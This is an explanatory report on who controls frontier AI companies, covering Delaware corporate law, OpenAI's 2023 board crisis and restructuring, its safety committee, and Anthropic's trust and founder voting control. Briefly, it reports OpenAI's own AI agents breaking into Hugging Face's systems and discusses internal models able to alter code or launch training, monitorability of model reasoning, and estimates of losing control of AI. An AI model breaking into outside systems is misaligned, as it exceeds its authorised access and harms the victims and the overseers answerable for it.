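# Selecting and constraining the people who control frontier AI systems

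## The people who direct frontier AI and five questions about them

A frontier AI system is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the tools and computers that run it. A few companies build such systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In each company, a small group of executives and directors decides what to train, release or hold back, and government officials increasingly pressure them over those decisions. A controller is anyone whose decision, alone or in a vote, can cause a frontier AI system to be trained, released, altered or withdrawn.

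Few people control frontier AI, and the public has little say in who they are. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) objects that a handful of executives and officials settle high-stakes questions in private meetings, without political accountability. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, also worries about a future in which a few companies or people control the technology and nobody else has a voice, according to *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (Wheatley, 2026).

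Lawmakers need a more precise definition than "most capable". California's September 2025 statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. A fixed number becomes outdated quickly in this field, so the legislature told a state department to review the definition every year.

### Five decisions

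The first decision is whether to start a training run. It commits the computers and is the last decision made before the system begins to exist. A company can also stop a run partway. OpenAI paused some training and testing in 2026 when a model called Astra approached the company's own "critical" level of hacking ability, according to the *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026) from Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of OpenAI's recent restructuring.

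Release, which the California statute calls deployment, means making the model available to third parties. Use inside the company gets less attention and may matter as much. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that companies often run "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and that an internal system may be able to change the company's code or launch further training runs. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that far less is known about how developers decide on internal use than about how they decide on release. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) raises the possibility of insiders misusing such systems with no outsider watching.

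Someone also has to set the rules for the model's conduct, such as which requests it refuses, and for the company, such as which tests a model must pass and what happens if it fails. Whoever can rewrite a company's tests can release a model that the old tests would have held back, and companies often rewrite them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, is the ninth version since September 2023.

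The remaining decision is whether to withdraw a model. A company can cut off access to a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot withdraw a model after publishing its weights (the numbers that training produces), because anyone can copy them.

The table shows who can usually take each decision, going largely by the procedures that Anthropic and OpenAI publish.

| Decision | Who normally takes it | Who else can stop or force it |
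|---|---|---|
| Start a training run | Chief executive and senior staff | Directors |
| Release a model | Chief executive, on advice from safety staff | Directors; trustees in some cases; officials |
| Use a model inside the company | Chief executive and senior staff | Directors, if they hear of it in time |
| Set the rules | Chief executive proposes, directors approve | Trustees, where the company must consult them; legislators and officials |
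| Withdraw a model | Chief executive | Directors; officials |

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, make the "ultimate determination" on development and deployment. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body of trustees. The board and the trust must approve the decision only when the case for going ahead rests heavily on the argument that rivals' systems create much of the danger anyway. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the result.

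Officials can press AI companies to slow down or to keep going. Austin recounts that President Trump threatened the frontier companies with criminal and regulatory action if they tried to slow down.

The table does not include controlling shareholders, who have enough votes to elect the board. Their power lies in choosing the directors, and understanding how far it extends requires some knowledge of company law.

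### Five questions, and how they apply to a company director

The same five questions apply to every person who controls a frontier AI system: what qualifies them, who selects them, how long they serve, how others can remove them, and what they are accountable for. An ordinary company director is a useful first case because most arrangements at AI companies modify that role. The relevant law is mostly that of Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated.

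Shareholders own a company's stock but do not run the company. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* provisions, the board of directors manages the business or directs the people who do. The board hires and can fire the chief executive. Even a shareholder with most of the votes has to work through the board. *Chancery Invalidates Attempt of Majority Stockholder to Appoint Officers* (2015) describes a case in which the court refused to let such a shareholder install new officers directly.

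A director must be a human being. A company may add other qualifications in its charter or bylaws but doesn't have to, so someone who knows nothing about AI can join an AI developer's board without any outside check on their record.

Shareholders elect directors for one-year terms unless the company has chosen otherwise. The usual alternative is staggered terms, in which the board is divided into up to three groups whose terms end in different years. With three equal groups, a hostile majority of shareholders needs two annual meetings to take over the board. A board or a government may appoint other controllers, and some sit on a self-appointing body, whose members choose their own successors.

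Shareholders with a majority of the votes can ordinarily remove a director at any time and for any reason. If the board has staggered terms, they can remove a director only for cause, meaning on stated grounds such as misconduct or incapacity, unless the charter provides otherwise. Disagreement over policy does not count as cause. Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation* explains that directors cannot remove one another. A chief executive has less protection by default, because the bylaws or the board determine how long an officer serves.

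*The Delaware Way*, an official guide from the State of Delaware, describes two duties that directors owe to the company and its shareholders. The duty of loyalty forbids directors to put their own interests first or to have the company break the law for profit. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide. Courts enforce the duty of care lightly. Under the business judgment rule, a judge will not second-guess a decision that directors without a conflict of interest made carefully and in good faith, even if it turned out badly. Courts step in only when carelessness amounts to gross negligence, and even then a company's charter can free directors from paying damages. A board that studied a risky model before releasing it would therefore have little to fear from a lawsuit by its own shareholders, even if the release proved disastrous.

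### Public benefit corporations and dual-class shares

According to Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change of Control* (2026), directors of an ordinary Delaware company may weigh other people's interests only so far as this serves the shareholders' financial interests. Directors still have room for caution, because they could defend a delayed release as protecting the company's long-run value, and a court would seldom disagree.

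A public benefit corporation, the form that OpenAI and Anthropic have both adopted, is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, a public purpose named in the charter, and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. The form expands directors' discretion much more than it limits it. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* provisions, directors owe no duty to the public who are supposed to benefit. Only shareholders can sue over how directors balance these interests, and they must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. At a private company worth $500 billion, a 2% stake is worth $10 billion.

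Delaware's Court of Chancery first ruled on these duties in July 2026. A private company short of capital had agreed to financing that would raise two investors' stake from about 25% to nearly 85%, and other shareholders sued the directors who negotiated the deal. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, 2026) explains that the court rejected the usual rule for a sale of control, under which directors must seek the best value for shareholders. It then dismissed the claims because the plaintiffs had not adequately challenged the decision as uninformed or self-interested. The same reasoning would presumably protect a board whether it held back a lucrative model for the public's sake or released it, provided the directors had informed themselves and had no conflict of interest.

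Dual-class shares can let founders elect the board while owning a minority of the company, because some shares, usually the founders', carry far more votes per share than the rest. If a founder owns 100 shares with ten votes each and outside investors own 900 with one vote each, the founder has a tenth of the equity but 1,000 of the 1,900 votes, or about 53%. The board can still dismiss a founder who is chief executive, but the founder can then elect a new board. A charter can also give one class of shares the right to choose particular directors, and then only that class can remove them without cause. OpenAI's nonprofit parent appoints the company's directors through a special class of stock.

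### Explaining a decision, and paying for it

The fifth question has two parts that people often confuse. Answerability is the duty to explain and justify a decision to someone entitled to ask. A sanction is a consequence imposed on a person for a bad decision, such as dismissal, a fine, a ban or prosecution. Either can exist without the other. A public benefit corporation must report to its shareholders at least every two years on how well it has served its purpose, but there is no penalty if the report shows poor results. Shareholders who remove a director without cause impose a sanction, but they need not hear an explanation first.

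Legal power also doesn't guarantee the practical ability to use it. OpenAI's directors used their legal power to dismiss Altman in November 2023, but he was back within days. A lack of information can disable an overseer as thoroughly as a revolt can. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a board committee of the nonprofit parent, can halt a model's release, and its chair has testified that it formally requested a delay twice and met no resistance. But the coalition Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that this committee of part-time directors has its own staff. The coalition also could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the warning signs that preceded July 2026, when OpenAI's own AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The two delays are good evidence that the committee's power is real, but little evidence of how it would handle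 a danger that management had failed to notice or chosen not to mention. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) lists four things a controller needs in order to say no: authority, information, independence and time.

### The trouble with job security

Independence is the hardest of the four to arrange, because it usually means making someone difficult to dismiss.

Suppose a company has finished a model that, in testing, guided a novice through most of an attack on a water utility. The safety staff want eight more weeks before release. But a rival has just released a better model, a funding round closes on Friday, and the investors who hold most of the votes tell the chief executive to release the model or leave. If the board can dismiss her for any reason, her refusal delays the release by perhaps a week, because the directors need the same investors' votes at the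 next election and will replace her with someone more willing. If she instead has a five-year term and can be removed only for cause, she can wait the eight weeks despite the investors' objections.

With one fact changed, the safety staff still want eight weeks and the directors agree with them, but the chief executive thinks the tests are silly and wants to win. She keeps her post under the same clause that protected her before, because poor judgement is not misconduct. The model is released unless somebody else has the power to block it.

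No drafter can write a clause that protects only good judgement, because the people who would apply it disagree about which judgement is good. A drafter can, however, separate the power to stop a decision from the power to dismiss the person who made it. The directors in the second story could then block the release without dismissing the chief executive. This helps a good deal, but it shifts the problem to whoever holds the power to block. They need protection from pressure, and somebody has to be able to remove them if they use the power badly or never use it.

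Security of tenure does not guarantee independence either. Overseers who face no threat of dismissal can still be captured, meaning that they come to serve those they oversee or those who appointed them. The hope of a later job may be enough to cause this, as may relying on the company for every fact.

### Whether the choice of people matters

A sceptic could accept all of this and still argue that if AI systems and their makers must follow good rules, it hardly matters who is in charge. Much of the policy debate also focuses on rules. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes a dispute over whether to regulate AI models or their uses, and argues for regulating large developers instead. None of these options addresses the character of the person in charge. An analysis in Just Security argues on democratic grounds that a society should not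 have to depend on the moral restraint of corporate leaders when power grids and elections are at stake.

Competition strengthens the objection. Anthropic's policy says that a company that pauses alone may leave the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. Anthropic therefore does not commit unconditionally to the standards it recommends for the whole industry. Under that pressure, a scrupulous chief executive and a reckless one might release the same model in the same month.

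Rules still leave discretion to someone, and the present ones leave a lot. California requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it, but the developer writes the framework and picks the thresholds. European law obliges companies to reduce the cybersecurity risks of their models without specifying by how much, according to the same Just Security analysis. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy both sets of rules, has detailed tiers of dangerous capability, but someone must still make a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence about whether a model has reached a given tier. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that rules shift discretion to whoever defines, measures and verifies the conditions that trigger them, rather than abolishing it.

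This does not show that people matter more than rules. The point about competition also remains largely valid, because a better chief executive at one company cannot slow down the others. The choice of person matters more when the rules leave more to judgment. Counting training operations requires very little judgment, but deciding whether a model's remaining risks are acceptable is almost entirely a matter of judgment. Legislators could leave less of that decision to chief executives, for instance by requiring an outside tester's approval before release. That would shift some discretion to the tester, and someone would then have to choose the tester, set the length of the appointment and decide the grounds for ending it.

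## OpenAI: the dismissal of its chief executive and the board built afterwards

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory and added a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise money. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board still had strong legal control over the whole enterprise, including the power to dismiss the chief executive. Microsoft had put in billions of dollars, but neither it nor any other investor could vote on who the directors were. The directors appointed new members themselves and, unlike the directors of an ordinary Delaware company, could remove one another by majority vote.

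Three of the six directors worked for the company: Altman, its president Greg Brockman, who chaired the board, and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. Fortune (2023) listed the three outside directors as Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

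Three directors had left the board earlier in 2023, and the rest could not agree on replacements. TBPN Digest (2025), a secondhand source, reports that Altman and Brockman repeatedly blocked safety specialists whom other directors wanted to appoint. A board that appoints its own members cannot fill vacancies if it splits evenly. The vacancies also left OpenAI's board so small that four people could dismiss the chief executive.

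### Five days in November 2023

On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman and removed him from the board. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned the same day. In their announcement, quoted in Neuron Makers' *The Blip*, the directors said Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and had hindered its work, but they gave no examples. They named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive.

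Investors and staff spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return. When talks failed on Sunday, the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft then announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new AI research group and offered jobs to any OpenAI employees who wanted to follow them. About 700 of the 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Murati signed it, as did Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier.

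Four days after the dismissal, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats. Gizmodo's *The Old OpenAI Board* describes Toner and McCauley as the first victims of Altman's comeback. D'Angelo stayed on the board. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, joined as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, also joined.

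In exchange for the departures from the board, Altman and Brockman returned without their board seats, and Altman agreed to an outside investigation of the affair. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, when the investigation ended.

### What the dismissal was about

The law firm WilmerHale carried out the investigation. It found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concerns about AI safety, had prompted the dismissal (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). It also concluded that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. OpenAI published only a short summary, so outsiders cannot judge how the investigators weighed the evidence.

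In a 2024 interview, Toner said all four directors had concluded, after years of dealing with Altman, that they could not believe what he told them. She said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had not told the directors he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund while he presented himself as having no financial interest in the company. She also accused him of lying to other directors to push her off the board after she co-published a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. OpenAI did not respond when Fortune (2024) asked for comment.

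Toner's account and the investigators' finding conflict less than they appear to. She also said that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety procedures, and that the directors therefore could not tell whether those procedures worked. If that is true, the breakdown in trust was a safety problem, even though no particular model set off the dismissal. Part-time directors learn most of what they know about a company from its chief executive. Once they stop believing him, they cannot supervise anything he describes, including the safety tests.

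Later evidence showed where the directors had got their information. In October 2025, Sutskever was questioned under oath for a lawsuit that Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, had brought over the company's move away from its nonprofit purpose. Sutskever said that he had written the outside directors a 52-page memo on Altman's conduct, and that most of the screenshots in it had come from Murati. According to Wall Street Journal reporting, summarised by the blogger Zvi in *OpenAI #12*, the directors were counting on Murati's support, and partly for that reason felt unable to reveal that much of their evidence came from her. Zvi argues that any responsible board would have voted to remove Altman if the reported facts are true. He may well be right, but the directors still carried out the decision badly.

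### Why the dismissal did not last

Nobody seriously disputed that the directors had the power to dismiss Altman, but they had no way to keep the company running afterwards.

When the board dismissed Altman, OpenAI was arranging a sale of employees' shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. Nearly 800 employees stood to profit, according to TBPN Digest, and a company in chaos could not have completed the sale. The letter does not show how many people signed for the money, how many out of loyalty to Altman, and how many because everyone around them was signing. But a board that dismisses a chief executive just before a large payout should expect the staff to take his side.

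Microsoft's offer to hire the employees made their threat to resign believable. Resigning is normally risky, and 700 people cannot all find good jobs in a week, but the offer removed most of that risk. Microsoft also had a licence to OpenAI's technology and supplied the computers that ran it, so the same people could have resumed much the same work there. The directors had a duty to see that advanced AI benefited humanity, but if they had held firm, most of the research would probably have moved to an ordinary listed company over which they had no authority.

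By staying silent, the directors then lost whatever support they might have won. They gave the staff an accusation but no example of the conduct behind it. They may have published nothing in order to protect Murati as a source, but as Zvi points out, that does not explain why they failed to confide in Murati herself. Employees had to choose between a leader most of them liked and four people who would not explain themselves. An explanation might have divided the staff, but it would not have changed the value of their shares, and Microsoft's offer would still have stood, so candour alone might not have saved the decision.

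The directors had no dependable successor either. Murati held the post for two days and then sided with the staff. Shear came from outside, had no following in the company and had played no part in the decision. Before announcing a dismissal, a board needs a replacement who knows the reasons for it and will still accept them days later.

A power to block a particular release avoids several of these difficulties. The company doesn't have to find a successor, and the staff keep the leader they chose. Blocking a release can also reduce the value of their shares, but by less than a dismissal would, and perhaps only for a few weeks. OpenAI's present structure relies heavily on this kind of power.

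### The 2025 restructuring

OpenAI spent much of 2025 negotiating a new corporate form that would let it raise more money. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had a say because they are responsible for protecting the nonprofit's charitable assets. In October 2025 both allowed the change, with conditions. The for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and a 26% stake.

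The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the conditions. The Foundation's special class of stock gives its board the sole power to appoint the company's directors and a power to remove them. The board may give up this stock. It must notify the attorney general at least 21 days before consenting to a change of control or a material reduction in the stock's rights. OpenAI is reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner, and Not For Private Gain has asked it to confirm that the Foundation's powers will survive the sale.

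The company's charter requires its directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide questions of safety and security. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. This is much stricter than the rule for directors of other public benefit corporations, who balance their purpose against returns. Its reach depends on what counts as a question of safety. Almost any decision to release a frontier model affects both safety and revenue, and Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has not explained publicly where it draws the line.

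The Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it, and can also require less drastic measures to reduce a risk. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told KPBS (2025) that the committee is meant to have a "pretty active role" under the agreement.

Management, though, makes the initial decision to release a model. Senior staff give advice under the Preparedness Framework but, as Stokel-Walker explains, Altman or someone designated in his place decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The committee can veto a release. OpenAI last revised the framework in April 2025, before the restructuring, and according to Not For Private Gain, the text does not mention the committee's power under the agreements to stop a deployment.

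If the company needs the committee's consent for each release, it cannot release a model until the committee acts, but if the committee only has a right to step in, the company can release a model when the committee is too busy or badly informed to object. The memorandum promises the committee an "effective approval right" under a contract between the Foundation and the company. Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, testified about a "final review" of models at the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, which suggests that the committee does review models before release. OpenAI has not published the contract, so its exact terms remain unknown.

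The memorandum addresses some of the five questions about controllers but not others. It sets no length of term and requires no knowledge of AI. Its requirements on answerability are stricter. The company must publish a report on its mission at least once a year. Members of a Foundation committee must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior company staff must be available every quarter. Disputes go to a San Francisco court. None of these provisions gives the attorney general a role in choosing directors. The company had not published its first annual report by September 2026, about a month before it was due.

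### One set of directors on two boards

In early September 2026, nine of the Foundation's ten directors also sat on the company's board. The Foundation had the power to remove the company's directors, but almost everyone voting would be deciding whether to remove themselves. If the company's directors unanimously approved a reckless release and the tenth Foundation director objected, he could call for their dismissal but would lose the vote nine to one.

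Not For Private Gain counts six of the ten directors as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Taylor runs a company that builds customer-service chatbots on OpenAI's models. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, lead Nubank and BNY, two banks that are OpenAI customers. The memorandum requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent but lets the company's board decide who qualifies. If the board rules out only employees and managers, every director except Altman qualifies.

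Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, regards the agreement as stronger than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly giving out grants. But she told Stokel-Walker that for directors who serve on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The Foundation funds its charity from its stake in the company, which is worth close to $200 billion, so even a director who cares only about the charitable work has a reason to want the share price to rise.

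Shared membership has an advantage. The directors of 2023 complained that they could not find out what was happening in the company, and people who sit on the company's board hear more. The memorandum is meant to give Kolter, the committee's chair, that benefit without the overlap. He may not sit on the company's board, but he can attend all its meetings and those of its committees. He also receives everything regularly sent to its directors, plus anything else they receive about safety and security. But if management keeps a problem from the company's directors, this clause does not entitle him to hear of it.

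### Kolter and Christiano

The committee was much less independent at first. When OpenAI announced it in May 2024, Taylor was its chair and Altman was one of its four members (OpenAI, 2024), so the chief executive was helping to oversee his own decisions. Altman left the committee in September 2024 (Morris, 2024).

Kolter had joined the board and the committee a month before. He directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and, according to OpenAI, works mainly on the safety and robustness of AI models. He can follow a technical argument about whether a safeguard works. TBPN Digest reports that Toner and McCauley had felt unable to do this. His career does not depend on OpenAI, but he has a demanding job elsewhere and oversees one of the world's largest AI developers part-time.

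In September 2026 the Foundation added Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. He is also a non-voting observer on the company's board. At OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, he led research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. He later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, published that month, Christiano (2026) wrote that AI companies in general, including OpenAI, were not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and said these figures were his personal beliefs rather than the output of a model. He joined because he thought OpenAI could reduce the danger considerably if it rose to the occasion. He wrote that joining was neither an endorsement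 nor a criticism of the company's safety practices, and he asked the world to judge all developers by conduct that outsiders can verify.

Christiano kept a government post when he took the seat. In its announcement, the OpenAI Foundation describes him as a current senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a part of the US Commerce Department that evaluates frontier models. It says that in that role he will recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. This deals with the most obvious conflict, because he will not be testing OpenAI's or its rivals' systems for the government, but he will still know anything he learned about those rivals in earlier evaluations.

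His appointment also bears on a promise to the two states. According to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the Foundation had a year to ensure that at least two of its directors, including the committee's chair, did not serve on the company's board. Christiano is the second such director. California's wording instead specifies one "current" Foundation director besides the chair. Christiano counts if "current" refers to those in office at the deadline, but not if it refers to those who were directors in October 2025. The first reading seems more natural, since the purpose was to reduce the overlap between the boards. Nine of the eleven Foundation directors now sit on both boards, so his arrival has barely changed the balance of votes.

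Kolter and Christiano have expertise and, as far as anyone can tell, independent minds, but they owe their seats to a board on which the company's own directors hold a large majority. Those directors deserve some credit for choosing a critic. However, the memorandum gives neither man a fixed term or protection from removal by the same majority. It names Kolter as chair at the time of the restructuring without specifying how long he keeps the post. The Foundation can even reduce the committee's authority if it gives the attorney general advance notice.

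### What the committee has stopped

Kolter testified that, besides the two delays the committee formally requested, its questions or requests for data before the final review had held a model back on many other occasions. These informal delays may matter more than the formal ones, because a company that expects hard questions has a reason to prepare better answers. OpenAI has not disclosed which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. There is no public record of the committee cancelling a release. Management did not resist the two formal requests, so nobody yet knows what would happen if Altman refused one.

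At the same trial Taylor described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that does research and "ensures safety". He was answering a question about whether the nonprofit had its own safety researchers, so Not For Private Gain may read too much into the remark. It does, however, reflect where the safety staff work. Kolter told the court that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, and the teams he listed belong to the company.

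Management can rearrange those teams and dismiss their members. In 2026 the company split up the group that assessed catastrophic risks from its models and moved the work on biological and cyber risks into the teams that build the systems. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* gives the case for this, which is that a central risk team can become a place where warnings are filed and forgotten, and that many security organisations have made the same change and called it an improvement. But the committee may find it harder to get a frank opinion from people who answer to the managers in charge of shipping the product.

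### The firings of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three members of its safety staff. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in that July. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident independently.

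OpenAI says the three broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. It told Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving multiple violations, which it has not described. In a public statement quoted by Chan (*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026), the company said that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust.

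The researchers replied on 8 October with a four-page letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, addressed first to the Safety and Security Committee. Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking to the press and say they dealt with outsiders only as their jobs required. Korbak says OpenAI told him, only orally, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. According to the letter, the company was still working out its rules for the investigation while it was under way, and he tried to follow them as they stood.

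Wang says the reason she heard for her dismissal was that she had gone into an executive's email. She says the company had given her access for recruiting and its IT staff had failed to remove it when she asked. By her account, she then opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. Balesni had been seeking agreement with other companies to preserve monitorability, meaning people's ability to follow a model's written reasoning and spot bad intentions in it. He says he kept his managers informed, discussed the work with board members and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

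The researchers accept that Wang opened the email and that Korbak and Balesni communicated extensively with outsiders. They dispute whether any of this broke the rules and whether it justified dismissal. OpenAI could settle part of the argument by publishing the rules and the dates on which it adopted them. Until it does, an outsider cannot tell whether the company punished real carelessness with secrets or used a technicality against inconvenient staff. Either way, the remaining staff could become more reluctant to talk to outside experts if they do not know which conversations are forbidden.

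News coverage of the dispute mentions no reply or action by the committee, though it may have acted in private. It is unclear whether the committee could have reversed the dismissals, because its right of approval covers company actions "relating to safety and security" and the contract that would define that phrase is unpublished. Its duty to oversee safety practices seems to cover at least an inquiry into whether safety staff can still speak freely, since the committee relies on what they report.

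The letter asked OpenAI to keep a promise that Altman had made on 12 September, to give independent evaluators lasting access like that of employees. The writers feared that the company would use their dismissal as a reason to end or restrict its work with METR. OpenAI has not ended that work. On 16 November it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR would be one of four outside organisations working on its premises. But NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. OpenAI agrees the scope of the work with each organisation, and can redact confidential information from the organisation's reports and ask it to delay publication. The committee could still learn a good deal from assessors whom management cannot fire, though management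 has considerable influence over what they see.

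## Anthropic: an independent trust beside founders with majority votes

The people who can dismiss OpenAI's directors are mostly the directors themselves. Anthropic tried to avoid this by letting a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, choose most of its board. The trust's members hold no stake in the company.

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, including Dario Amodei, its chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, its president and board chair. When the company went public in November 2026, it gave the seven founders a majority of the votes on most matters shareholders decide. Stokel-Walker asks who can say no when commercial interests conflict with the company's mission. The trust and the founders can each block some decisions, and much depends on whether the employees take a side.

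### How the trust works

In 2023 Anthropic created a special class of stock, Class T, and gave it to the trust. Class T carries no right to profits and no vote on ordinary shareholder business, but its holder can elect and remove certain directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a plan for the trust to elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three. By October 2026 the trust was entitled to elect four of seven.

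An ordinary trust exists for particular people, such as a donor's grandchildren, who can sue trustees for misusing its property. Anthropic's is a purpose trust, which pursues an aim instead. It shares the company's aim of developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Since a purpose trust has no beneficiaries who could sue, somebody else has to be able to enforce it. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critical essay from the website AI Lab Watch, quotes the trust's lawyers, who list the company and groups of stockholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough, but not the general public.

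The trust has five trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, although Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search. Only the other trustees, not the company, can decline to renew a trustee. A trustee who keeps disagreeing with the others could therefore be gone within a year, whereas central bankers often have many years of job security.

The trustees have little duty to explain themselves to outsiders. The trust does not have to make public filings, as the pseudonymous blogger loops points out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026).

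According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the trust has no authority over strategy or daily management. The company must notify it before certain major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Trustees who object to a step have to work through the board, by urging their directors to oppose it and replacing any who refuse with people who might. This process could take weeks, while a company can release a model in an afternoon. The trust is therefore much better suited to deciding what kind of people supervise Anthropic than to stopping a particular release.

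### The founders' share

In September 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company was asking shareholders to give the founders joint control of most votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, gave the details the next month.

The founders jointly own a company that holds a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of every director whom the trust does not choose. Public investors buy Class A shares, which carry one vote each but never more than 49.9% of the votes in total, so issuing more shares does not dilute the founders' majority. According to the prospectus, these investors "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote.

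The founders vote their share as a group, and four of the seven can decide how to use it. If no majority agrees, the share's votes follow the split among Class A shareholders, so the public has a real say only when the founders are divided. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that the share disappears once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days. If exactly three remained, two of them, possibly the Amodeis, could cast a majority of Anthropic's votes.

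A founder's say in these votes also does not depend on wealth. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity, and Lichtenberg notes that a founder could give away 98% without losing that say. This makes it easier for the founders to accept a fall in the share price for the sake of safety, but they would also lose less money if they ran the company badly.

According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, once the founders' share is gone, the board will split into three groups of similar size that serve staggered three-year terms. Public shareholders will then elect the directors whom the trust does not choose, which means three seats on a seven-member board. Because those seats could come up in three different years, an investor who bought most of the Class A shares might need three annual meetings to win them all, and the trust's four directors could still outvote the other three.

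Large American companies have mostly moved the other way, to electing every director each year, because this makes boards more responsive to shareholders. Anthropic wants its board to be less responsive to them. Once the founders leave, the trust will be the strongest power in the company for as long as the trust survives.

### Four directors against three

The trust's majority on the board gives it less control than it seems to. If the founders' three directors vote together, the trust's four can outvote them only by all agreeing, and the founders need just one of the four to win. The trust's directors can also disagree with the trustees, because they owe their duties to the company and the trustees' only real power over them is to replace them.

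In early October 2026, only three of the trust's four board seats were filled, because Jay Kreps had resigned in May and the trustees had not replaced him. The trust's remaining directors were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis; and Chris Liddell, a former White House official under Trump. The other three directors were the two Amodeis and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. With the votes of the other two, he could therefore have approved a release that all three of the trust's directors opposed.

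This happened because the trustees were slow or could not find a suitable person, and it required no plot. A body whose main power is to appoint directors gives up part of that power every month it leaves a seat empty. loops urged the trustees to fill the seat. A charter could prevent the problem by suspending the chief executive's casting vote whenever one of the trust's seats is vacant.

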